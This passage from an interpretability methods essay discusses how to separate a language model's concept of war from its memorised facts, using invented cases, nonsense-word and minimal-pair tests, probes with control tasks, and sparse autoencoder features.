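- **Generation:** produce an instance that meets certain constraints.
- **Editing:** change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

The failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification figure so that 1 would represent guessing, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, then failed to produce the rhymes when writing in that scheme.

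An online reply, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. It also objects that the study has no human baseline and that doubling the rates makes them look bigger. The reply halves the rates for all three tasks, although Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification rates. Its other two objections are fair. Without people's scores on the same items, nobody can say how unusual the models' errors are, and some items may be hard. For example, the test of psychological biases asked models to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

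Even if the result isn't peculiar to models, it matters for the choice of prompts because it shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can sort cases. Adding a few correct classifications to the keystone helped only modestly, so a model that defines war well and sorts a handful of conflicts correctly may still fail on the next ones. All seven models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the gap may be smaller in current models.

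*KLEAR* (2026) found a similar gap in three Korean models, using questions designed to require applying knowledge. In 288 of 514 wrong answers, the main error was misjudging the scope or conditions of a rule that the model had stated correctly. An example about war would be stating that a war needs organised sides, then wrongly deciding that two gangs with commanders and supply lines aren't organised. The design of the questions partly explains why such errors were so common, since application failures of all kinds made up 67% to 73% of the errors on the new questions but only 42% to 44% on the source questions.

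Mancoridis and colleagues also tested models for consistency. Each model generated an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then classified its own output as one or the other in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in under 2%. This test would be easy to run on war because it needs no human labels, but it would miss the error of a model that consistently classifies every gang fight as a war.

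Asking a model to judge a definition isn't much safer than asking it to produce one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. Every model missed the fault in 69 of them, and 62 of those faults were omissions. For example, the models accepted a definition of "conversational" that no longer specified that the interaction is between a user and a system. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one other model rejected. The paper's explanation is that models can use background knowledge to fill in what is missing. A model might therefore accept "A war is an armed conflict" more readily than "A war is an armed conflict between organised groups or individuals", although neither definition excludes a duel. A model that accepts the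 shorter version may be reading it charitably rather than lacking the concept.

A researcher can also reverse the task by giving a description and asking for the word. This has much the same weakness, because a model that has memorised "war: armed conflict between organised sides" can match the description to that definition. Unusual wording makes matching harder, as in "Two governments pay thousands of young people to kill each other until one gives up a valley." But the prompt still tests only a clear case, and much of the skill in using a concept lies in judging unclear ones.

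### Invented cases

Norvia and Tesk are invented, so a model can't have memorised whether the fighting between them was a war and has to work out the answer from the description. But words like "armies" and "shelled" occur so often near "war" that a model could answer correctly from word association, without using the concept.

Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, made association less useful by moving a familiar idea into a strange setting. They described a flat world of sentient shapes, in which shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council and no shape chooses its number of angles. They asked seven models how to make this world just according to John Rawls or Robert Nozick. Rawls allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, while Nozick judged a distribution by whether people acquired and exchanged their holdings fairly. Asghari and Biały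 graded the answers as they would students' essays, with separate marks for recalling the theory, applying it and reflecting on the answer.

Only QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model, did well on all three for both philosophers. It compared the number of angles to a natural talent and considered whether a council of triangles could be just if it governed for the benefit of hexagons. Other models' recall of a theory didn't always match their ability to apply it. Llama 3.3-70B recalled Nozick's theory but didn't apply it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with Rawls's. Gemma-2-27B recalled Nozick's theory only partly but applied it correctly.

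This is the kind of pattern one would look for in a test of concept knowledge and fact knowledge, but the evidence is slight. It comes from comparing different models, not one model before and after damage, and the grades depend on two people's judgement of free-form answers. Asghari and Biały also acknowledge that the philosophers' names, or phrases such as "less angles", might call up similarly structured sentences from the training data.

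They checked that the scenario was new by searching for each philosopher's name together with geometric shapes. That search would miss Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884), which is also about a flat world of shapes with social ranks. In the novel, shapes with more sides rank higher, the opposite of the scenario. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both reversed the scenario's ranking in the same way, treating the shapes with fewer angles as disadvantaged. The models may have treated having less of anything as a disadvantage, or they may have drawn on the novel. Either way, the mistake shows how hard it is to invent a case that nothing in the training data resembles.

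### Nonsense words

Replacing "war" with a nonsense word removes the word's associations. In one version, a researcher gives "blick" the properties of war and asks which events are blicks. A model can answer by applying this definition even if it had no concept of war beforehand, so the prompt measures reasoning from a definition as much as stored knowledge. In the reverse version, the researcher tells the model that a blick is a war and asks what else is true of blicks, so the model has to supply the properties of war from its own knowledge.

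*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) used this second version on a large scale. The test has 49,280 pairs of concepts, one with a certain property and one without it. The model had to give the same phrase a higher probability after the concept with the property, for example "can fly" after "A robin" rather than after "A penguin". Further tests on the animals put a nonsense word between the concept and the property, and then added a second nonsense word as a distractor. The table gives the average accuracy of 22 models on the animal items, where guessing scores 50%.

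| Test | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No nonsense word | A robin can fly. | 67.1% |
| Nonsense word | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 47.2% |

Without the distractor, the models did slightly better with nonsense words than with real animals. But on the items where they had wrongly preferred the penguin in the simple test, they still chose correctly 41.3% of the time in the nonsense-word version. A model that doesn't associate flying with robins more than penguins has no good basis for concluding that a wug can fly, so it probably got some of these items right by luck or by reacting to surface cues. Placing the distractor nearest the question reduced average accuracy to chance.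 GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, fell 26 points below chance, which suggests it often chose whichever nonsense word came last.

For war, an item of the hardest kind would be "A blick is a war. A fep is a flood. Therefore, a blick has at least two sides." The model should give "has at least two sides" a higher probability after "a blick" than after "a fep". Replacing "flood" with a concept more similar to war, such as "riot", would test a finer distinction. In COMPS, accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the two concepts were similar.

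These models are old, and they may have been capable of more than a short prompt with no examples could show. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, added examples and instructions. Performance improved, but after a small change to the task some models relied on shallow cues again. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) uses two nonsense words in an item because, with only one, a model can judge it from the surrounding words without connecting the right property to the right thing.

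Similarity is a further complication. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) found in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* that models were more likely to extend a new property from a category to a member when the two were also highly similar. A model told that all wars have some invented property might therefore extend it to the Second World War more readily than to the Cold War, which would fit a concept of war based on a prototype better than one based on a definition.

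### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect, which here should be a defining feature of war. Any difference in the model's answers must then come from that feature. In practice, features tend to change together. Removing one side from a war, for example, also removes the return fire, the battles and any reason to make peace.

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, pair the sentences on both sides of the question. Each item has two contexts and two targets, as in this example for war:

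- Context 1: The Norvian army fired at the Teskan army.
- Context 2: The Norvian army fired alongside the Teskan army.
- Target 1: Norvia was at war with Tesk.
- Target 2: Norvia was on the same side as Tesk.

A model gets full marks for an item if *P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂)* and *P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)*, where *P(T | C)* is the probability of a target given a context. It gets half marks if only one of these holds. Each comparison keeps the target constant, so the model has to connect the target to the context, and it gains nothing if "was at war with" appeared more often in its training data than "was on the same side as".

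Ivanova and colleagues built 4,374 items about basic physical and social concepts, such as left and right or helping and hindering. They tested 20 models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The best model scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people and 0.50 for guessing. Models did best on social interactions, averaging 0.86, and worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62. Most did better when the researchers compared the models' probabilities than when they asked for a rating or a choice, so a wrong answer to "Was this a war?" may partly reflect trouble with the question's format.

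The test had five versions with different names and objects, which should not affect the answers. Two models' scores still varied by up to 0.07 between versions, compared with 0.02 for people. A set of war prompts therefore needs several pairs of invented countries, because results from a single pair might depend on names such as Norvia rather than on the concept of war.

There seem to be no published COMPS or EWoK scores for any leading model of 2026. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that both tests are in the official evaluation for this year's BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on relatively little text. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a French model trained on 100 million words scored between 49.9% and 51.0% on a translation of EWoK, about the same as guessing. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that initialising some of a small model's word vectors with information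 from images raised its COMPS score by 0.8 to 1.5 points across three training runs. Neither result is strong evidence about large models, which train on far more text and may do well on the original items.

### A two-by-two set for war

To separate the concept from the facts, a researcher needs at least four prompts, so that the kind of event and its fame can vary independently.

| | Famous | Invented |
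|---|---|---|
| **War** | In 1982, Britain and Argentina sent soldiers to Stanley to fight. | In 1982, Norvia and Tesk sent soldiers to Quell to fight. |
| **Football match** | In 1982, Italy and Brazil sent footballers to Barcelona to play. | In 1982, Norvia and Tesk sent footballers to Quell to play. |

All four prompts have 11 words, the same grammatical structure and the same year. None contains the word "war" or "match". The 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina would have given the famous prompts nearly the same two sides, but commentators have often linked it to the Falklands War, so it might evoke a war.

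Prompts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Models often have a single token for "Argentina" but may split "Norvia" into two or three. In the Gemma experiment, the tokenizer split 10 of the 20 words, including "limestone". The researcher should run every prompt through the model's tokenizer and replace names until the counts match. Every prompt should also have the same ending, such as "People would call this event a". All four prompts then have "a" as their last token, at the same position, so she can compare the activations there without the token itself being a difference between prompts. She could later use those activations to train and test a probe.

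The same ending gives a behavioural score, which is the log probability of "war" as the next word minus the log probability of "match". For illustration, suppose a model produces these scores:

| | Famous | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| War | +5 | +3 |
| Football match | −5 | −3 |
| Difference | 10 | 6 |

A model that relied only on memorised labels would have a difference of about 10 in the famous column and 0 in the invented one. The difference of 6 in the invented column means that this model can sort events it hasn't memorised. The extra 4 points for famous events might come from memorised facts, or just from familiar names. A third column with real countries and an invented event, such as Norway and Peru sending soldiers to Quell, would help distinguish these explanations. If its difference is also 10, familiar names are enough to explain the extra points.

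To test fact knowledge, the researcher can keep the four sentences and change the ending to "The winner was". A model that knows the relevant facts can answer Britain and Italy for the famous events, but no fact or concept determines a winner for the invented ones. An intervention that damages only fact knowledge should make the answers about winners less accurate and leave the difference of 6 mostly unchanged.

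Word association could still produce the whole difference of 6, because "soldiers" and "fight" appear only in the wars, and "footballers" and "play" only in the matches. Exchanging the words gives two further prompts. In one, two countries send soldiers to Quell to play, which is not a war. In the other, they send footballers there to fight, which is probably a brawl. A model that calls either event a war may be responding to a single word. A full study would also need dozens of events in each cell and contrasts other than football, including riots, strikes and sieges. If people answered the same items, the researcher could discard any that everyone finds unclear.

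### When an invented war resembles a real one

A model can recognise a real war even when the names in the prompt are invented. If a country lands troops on cold islands it has long claimed, and a richer country 8,000 miles away sends a fleet to take them back, the prompt describes the Falklands War. A model can classify it by recognising the original, and can even name the winner. Invented names can also point to real places and wars, since "Norvia" resembles "Norway" and an ending such as "-stan" suggests a region and its recent wars.

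Even a nonsense word can carry associations. "Wug" names a birdlike creature in a well-known study of how children learn language, so a model might associate wugs with flying. When Misra and colleagues repeated their test with randomly generated words, the overall results were similar, but the models made a different choice about 20% of the time, which is another reason to use several invented names for each war.

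One check is to ask the model, in a separate run, which real war the description most resembles. The run should be separate because the question itself may prompt the model to recall a war. If the answer is the same every time, the description may be calling on facts about that war. Varied answers are not a concern, because a model can nearly always find some resemblance.

Perplexity gives a more exact check. It measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and for a text of *N* tokens it is

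exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of the tokens' log probabilities).

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Asghari and Biały used perplexity to confirm that four of their models had been trained on the two philosophers' work. The opening of the US Declaration of Independence scored 1.3 to 1.5, a famous passage by Rawls 2.3 to 4.0, and a remark by one of their colleagues 140 to 260.

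Comparing a model's perplexity on versions of the same story with different country names can help show whether an invented war is a real one in disguise. For example, if the story about the islands has a perplexity of 12 with most pairs of real countries but 5 with Britain and Argentina, it fits those two much better than the others and is probably a disguised Falklands War. If no pair stands out, there is no sign of a single original, though the story might still combine parts of several wars.

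The researcher can also change details that shouldn't affect the classification, such as moving the fighting from islands to a mountain pass or making the two countries neighbours. If the model stops calling it a war, its earlier answer depended on the story's resemblance to the real war. She could also reverse the real outcome, so that the richer country gives up and its rival keeps the islands. If the model then answers that the richer country holds them, it has probably taken the answer from memory and not from the story.

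These checks all rely on the model's outputs, so they can miss a memory that the model uses without mentioning. If a sparse autoencoder has a feature for the Falklands War, the researcher can see whether the story activates it. An inactive feature is weaker evidence than an active one, because the same information may be spread over other directions.

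## What a probe for "war" detects

The simplest probe for war is the difference between a model's average activations on texts about wars and its average activations on texts about other things. This difference is a direction that separates the two sets of texts, but the sets may differ in more than whether they describe a war. If the war texts are mostly history and the others are mostly sports reports, the probe may detect history instead of war.

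### Building the probe

The researcher runs every text through the model and saves the activation *h* at the same layer and position, such as the last token. She then takes four steps:

1. Average the activations of the war texts to get *m₁*, and those of the other texts to get *m₀*.
2. Subtract the averages to get *v* = *m₁* − *m₀*.
3. Divide *v* by its length to get *w*, a direction of length 1.
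4. Score each new text as *w·h*, and classify it as war if its score is above the midpoint between the scores of the two averages.

This method is crude but hard to beat. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for concept detection and steering on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. The activations in the toy example below have three. The first number measures how much a text describes organised sides fighting, the second how much military vocabulary it contains, and the third how much it sounds like a history book.

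| Training text | Fighting | Vocabulary | History | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean War | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6.67 |
| First World War | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.33 |
| Korean War | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Football match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Strike | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Wedding | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.33 |

The war texts average (2, 4, 4) and the other texts average (0, 0, 0), so *v* is (2, 4, 4). Its length is √(4 + 16 + 16) = 6, so *w* is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The two averages score 6 and 0, which puts the threshold at 3. The probe classifies all six texts correctly but does badly on three new ones.

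| New text | Fighting | Vocabulary | History | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented war, told in plain words | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | Not war |
| History of a peace conference | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4.67 | War |
| Review of a battle game | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4.00 | War |

The probe misclassifies all three texts, and the battle game scores as high as the Korean War. Yet the first number alone would have classified all nine texts correctly. The probe gives that number only half as much weight as each of the others, because the training texts differed more in vocabulary and style than in fighting.

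Choosing different comparison texts fixes this problem. Suppose the researcher replaces the football match, the strike and the wedding with histories of peace conferences, military parades and battle games, which average (0, 4, 4). Now *v* is (2, 0, 0), *w* is (1, 0, 0) and the threshold is 1. The invented war scores 2, while the peace conference and the battle game score 0.

### Five things to mistake for war

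With real activations, the researcher can't see what each number measures. She has to guess what besides war might separate her two sets of texts, and then write test sentences that have that property but don't describe war.

| The direction may track | Test sentence |
|---|---|
| The word "war" | The supermarkets are fighting a price war. |
| Military vocabulary | Her knight attacks the undefended bishop. |
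| Famous names | Napoleon was born in Corsica. |
| Dates | Henry Bessemer patented a way of making steel in 1856. |
| Historical style | Crowds flocked to the Great Exhibition from every corner of the kingdom. |

If a sentence like these scores high, the probe responds partly to the property in that sentence. The researcher also needs sentences that describe a war but have none of these properties, such as "The two valleys have each chosen leaders, and all spring they have been killing each other over the river."

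Peace negotiations and battle games are harder tests because they resemble wars in several ways. Negotiations have organised sides, generals, famous names and dates, but the parties talk instead of fighting. Some negotiations happen during the war, so the researcher should use talks held after the fighting has stopped. Battle games have sides, attacks and victories, but nobody gets hurt.

### Control tasks

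A probe might also succeed by learning a list of events. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random labels, can reveal this (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a control task for parts of speech in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, such as "verb", and keeps that tag wherever it appears in the texts.

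For war, the researcher would give each event a random label and apply it to every sentence about that event. The Crimean War and the Great Exhibition might both get A, while the Boer War and the Chicago World's Fair get B. A probe can predict these labels well only by memorizing which label each event has. If the probe's selectivity is low, it may have learned the real labels by memorizing events too.

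However, low selectivity can itself be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task for parts of speech, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe itself can learn a random task. An activation for a sentence about the Crimean War surely contains the event's name, which makes any label attached to that name easier to learn.

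A more serious limitation of high selectivity is that a probe can achieve it by detecting only historical style, since that style is real information in the activations. To rule this out, the researcher needs a control for style.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design a control for a probe. The researchers copied activations from a model's written-out reasoning into another run, and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes did better on the real labels,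 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same design would work for war, with decades in place of positions. The researcher would shuffle the labels "war" and "not war" only among texts about the same decade. If the probe only detected that a text was about a decade with many wars, shuffling would not lower its score.

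### From famous wars to invented ones

The most direct test of whether a probe depends on known facts is to train it on famous wars and test it on invented ones, then do the reverse. For illustration, suppose the results are as follows:

| | Tested on famous events | Tested on invented events |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on famous events | 98% | 61% |
| Trained on invented events | 94% | 95% |

The first probe relies on something that invented wars lack, such as names, dates or a historical style. The second probe detects famous wars even though it can't have learned to rely on fame, so the activations for famous and invented wars have something in common. That common feature could still be military vocabulary. If neither probe worked on the other kind of event, the model might represent wars from its training data differently from wars described only in a prompt.

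Sentences about the same war must all go into training or all into testing, because a probe that has learned to recognise the Crimean War will do well on new sentences about it. A probe can also fail this test because of its threshold even though its direction is useful, so the researcher should also count how often a war outscores a text that isn't about war. In the toy example, the invented war scored 1.33, well below the threshold of 3. It outscored the three training texts that weren't about war (the football match, the strike and the wedding), but not the peace conference or the battle game.

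### The angle between war and history

The researcher can also measure directly how much her war direction overlaps with historical style. She builds a second direction, *u*, from histories and modern texts, both without wars, again by subtracting one average from the other and dividing the result by its length. Since *w* and *u* both have length 1, *w·u* is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

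In the toy example, *u* is (0, 0, 1), so the cosine between *u* and *w* is 2/3 and the angle is about 48 degrees. After the researcher chose better comparison texts, *w* became (1, 0, 0) and the angle became 90 degrees.

Real activations have many more dimensions, where much smaller overlaps can matter. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4000), so a cosine of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a better baseline is the cosine between *u* and directions built from random splits of the researcher's own texts.

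The researcher could subtract the historical part of *w*, which would leave (1/3, 2/3, 0) in the first toy probe. The invented war and the peace conference would then tie at 1.33, and the battle game would score higher, at 3.33, because removing one confound leaves the others in place. Some overlap between war and history may be harmless, because most of the wars people write about are in the past.

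### Llama Scope feature 1440

Sparse autoencoders produce candidate war directions without labelled texts. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from Llama Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. This direction, feature 1440, is one of 32,768 features at layer 19 and is active on about one token in 870. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled it "events and discussions surrounding wars, particularly referencing historical contexts".

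The catalogue also lists the words that the feature promotes, meaning those whose scores as the next word it raises most. The usual way to estimate these is to multiply the feature's direction by the weights that convert the model's last activation into scores for every token. For feature 1440 they include:

| Promoted word | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| war | 0.19 |
| fought | 0.18 |
| engagements | 0.17 |
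| fronts | 0.16 |
| conflicts | 0.16 |
| Proxy | 0.16 |

These words suit wars in general ("Proxy" presumably comes from "proxy war"). The top ten include no year, country or particular war, which is some evidence that the feature represents the concept. The label points more towards history. The label and the promoted words can both be accurate, because the label describes the texts that activate the feature and the words describe its effect on the output. A feature active only in passages about the World Wars could still promote "fought". The estimate also ignores how the 12 layers after layer 19 use the feature.

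The label alone doesn't show whether the feature detects war in general or historical writing about war. If most text about wars is about past wars, a feature for war in general will mostly be active on history, and a model that labels it from examples may describe it as historical. A feature for historical writing about war would have much the same examples. Telling the two apart requires less common texts, such as those about present-day wars, invented wars and history without war. Neuronpedia's entry lists "No Known Activations", although GPT-4o mini's labelling method used pairs of tokens and activations. A researcher could collect the missing activations by running the matched prompts about famous and invented wars and football matches through the model. A feature for war in general should be active on both the famous and the invented war, while a feature for historical writing about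 war should be much weaker on the invented one.

Other entries give more reasons to distrust labels. Neuronpedia gives one feature two labels, "terms related to war, combat, and conflict" and "historical references related to war", and only the second mentions history. Labels from three models for a feature of Gemma 2 2B range from "World War" to "references to World War II and its historical context". Neuronpedia also lists "CollectionUtils" and "gruntled" among the words promoted by a feature labelled as historical events, "particularly wars and crises", though neither word has an obvious connection with wars or crises.

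Some war features seem to concern spelling. A GPT-2 Small feature that Neuronpedia labels "references to war" most strongly promotes "WAR" in capitals, and also "OPS", "ERA" and "FANTASY". Another, described there as responding to mentions of war, promotes "fare", "lords" and "riors", the endings of "warfare", "warlords" and "warriors". A third can only reflect the word or token itself, because Neuronpedia places it at the input to GPT-2's first layer, before the model has combined any word with its context. It still looks more conceptual than the other two, since it promotes "war", "wars", "warfare", "wartime" and "battle".

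Llama Scope has a second war feature, number 28779 at layer 23. According to Neuronpedia, the words it promotes include "war", "escalation", "nuclear", "military" and "Authorization". These suggest news about a war that might happen, whereas "fought" and "fronts" suggest one that is happening or has happened. The model's information about war may therefore be spread over several features, and a researcher who studied only feature 1440 would miss some of it.

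Neuronpedia shows example passages for at least one feature, which is most active on "II" in "World War II". Its activation is about 50 in each of the four strongest examples, although the passages have different subjects, including a radio show and the way Germans saw themselves after the Nazis' atrocities. The feature promotes "Memorial", "era", "Veteran" and "hower", the end of "Eisenhower". It clearly responds to the name of one war, so it is a feature for one instance of war. A probe trained mostly on texts about the Second World War could easily find a similar direction.

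### Representations that survive translation

A concept of war shouldn't depend on the English word, since a French speaker can have the same concept and call it "guerre". In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent a word's meaning separately from its language.

They used patching on Llama 2 7B as it translated single words. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, one layer at a time, with 200 pairs of prompts like these. The answer depended on the layer:

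| Layer of the copied activation | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The model therefore seems to determine the output language before the word. When Dumas and colleagues instead copied activations at the word to be translated, from an early layer onwards, the model output the Chinese word for "book", so the change had affected the meaning but not the language.

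This still left two explanations. The model might have one representation of BOOK for all languages, or it might have a German BOOK and a French BOOK and know how to translate each of them. To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a word over prompts in five input languages. If each activation is the sum of a shared meaning and a language part, then

average activation = meaning + average of the language parts,

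and the meaning survives. If meaning and language are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate. In fact, translation improved with the average, and the result held in five other models, including Llama 2 70B. The models could also describe the averaged representation in words.

Beaglehole and colleagues used a different method, an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, to extract concepts from several large models. According to Ham's *Technique to extract concepts from AI models can help steer and monitor*, the representations transferred between languages, and the researchers could combine several of them to steer a model.

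None of this shows that a concept is independent of facts. Averaging over languages removes only what differs between languages. If texts in German, Chinese and Russian all link war with the Second World War, the average will keep that link. A representation of the Crimean War should also be shared across languages, because the war has a name in every major language. Being shared across languages is therefore not enough to distinguish a concept from an instance.

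The averaging method is still useful if the researcher averages over wars. Each activation would then be the sum of a part for war and a part for the particular war. Averaging over the Crimean, Boer and Korean Wars should weaken the parts that differ, such as the dates, but whatever these wars have in common would remain, including the fact that they are all in the past. The first toy probe had the same fault, and the test with invented wars is the way to detect it.

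### Heads that copy meanings

Each layer of a model has several attention heads that work side by side. Researchers already knew of heads that copy text one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, carrying their meanings from one place to another.

Their method uses words with several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies single tokens would help the model predict "w". If a head also raises the probability of "ax" before "w" has appeared, it probably carries the whole word. They ranked every head on both abilities and found little overlap between the two groups of top heads.

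They then ablated the top heads of each kind. The effects in Llama 2 7B form a double dissociation:

| Task | Without the word-copying heads | Without the token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Worse | Mostly unaffected |
| Copying nonsense | Unaffected | Fails |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The models can still copy English words after either ablation because both kinds of head can copy them. Without 32 of the token-copying heads, the models began to paraphrase. For example, when asked to repeat some Python code, Llama 3 8B wrote a shorter program that did the same thing. The pattern was similar in a third model but less clear in a fourth, Pythia 6.9B.

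The word-copying heads also seem to be language-independent. When Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of 80 of them from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese.

This is good evidence that models handle meaning and wording partly separately. But Feucht and colleagues use "concept" for any word or name that a model treats as a unit. They identified the heads using 1,024 subjects from a dataset of facts such as "Paul Chambers plays bass", where the subject is an instance. The same heads would presumably carry "Crimean War" as readily as "warfare", so this separation differs from the one between a concept and facts about its instances.

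### Representations that survive a change of format

Changing the form of a question can alter a representation more than changing its language. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families examples of seven relations, such as opposites ("hot" to "cold") and categories ("apple" to "fruit"). They presented each relation in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

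Opiełka and colleagues compared two ways of summarising what a model computes. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer, which they found by patching. A concept vector is also a sum of head outputs, but from heads that respond similarly to the same relation in every format. To find those heads, they measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050. They then checked how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for each pair that shared a relation and a 0 for every other pair.

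Function vectors depended heavily on format. For a given relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors for prompts in the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, even when the prompts were about different relations. For concept vectors the average was 0.55, so format affected them too, but they grouped mainly by relation. The two kinds of vector also came from mostly different heads, with at most four of the top 20 in common in any model.

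In one steering experiment, for example, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, and ended with "salty". The model assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and only 2% to "sweet". They then added a vector for opposites, taken from each format in turn. The table shows the largest gains in percentage points.

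| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet, so the function vector from the French questions promoted an opposite in French. The one from multiple-choice questions promoted the bracket that comes before an answer. The concept vector promoted "sweet" every time.

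Concept vectors had almost no effect, however, when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads these vectors come from may detect a relation that other heads then carry out, or may be a backup that the model doesn't normally use. In an earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers found that Llama could form the right concept vector and still answer wrongly, and they found no stable representation for "previous" and "next". A war direction that stays the same across all formats may likewise have little influence on whether the model calls something a war.

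These "concepts" are also relations between words. Knowing that "hot" is the opposite of "cold" is different from being able to tell a war from a riot. Even the category task tests whether a model can go from "apple" to "fruit", not whether it can recognise an unfamiliar fruit. Invariance to format doesn't show independence from facts either, because a model could represent the date of the Crimean War the same way in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. But the method for choosing heads would suit the question about war well. A researcher could replace the relations with kinds of event and the formats with famous and invented cases, then look for heads that group famous and invented wars together.

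### Hierarchy, geometry and distance

War is a more general concept than civil war and a less general one than conflict. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, asked whether models handle general and specific concepts at different layers. They replaced one noun's activation with another's, for example that of "cherry" with that of "bagel" in "The color of a cherry is", and measured how much this raised the score of "brown". For each noun, they averaged the five layers with the largest effects, giving more weight to larger effects. In six models, the more specific concept had the earlier average layer about 61% to 78% of the time.

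This does not mean that models store instances before kinds, because Almeida and colleagues used animals, trees and food, and a category as narrow as bagels is still a kind. Their measure also depends on properties such as colour, so it shows where a generic claim about bagels becomes available, which may not be where a model distinguishes bagels from other bread. An equivalent study of war would have to include particular wars, such as the Crimean War, as well as kinds of war, such as civil war.

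Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, questions whether a concept is a single direction at all. He proposes that each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and that a concept is the region where an activation passes all of its thresholds. A toy example with two attributes shows the difference:

| Event | Organised sides | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| War | 2 | 2 |
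| Football match | 4 | 0 |
| Riot | 0 | 4 |

The three points lie on a straight line with war in the middle, so no single direction and threshold can separate war from both of the others. Two thresholds can, because only the war scores at least 1 for organised sides and at least 1 for violence. A difference-of-means probe might therefore fail on a model that represents war well, and a researcher could try separate probes for the defining features.

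Xiong tested the idea on five sets of words from WordNet, a large database of English words, and reports evidence that models' representations have this structure. One set covers events, which makes it more relevant to war than animals or food. But GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which words had them, so the test measures agreement with another model's judgements. The attributes can also include generic claims, so a region defined by "has organised sides" and "causes refugees" would mix the definition of war with knowledge about its effects.

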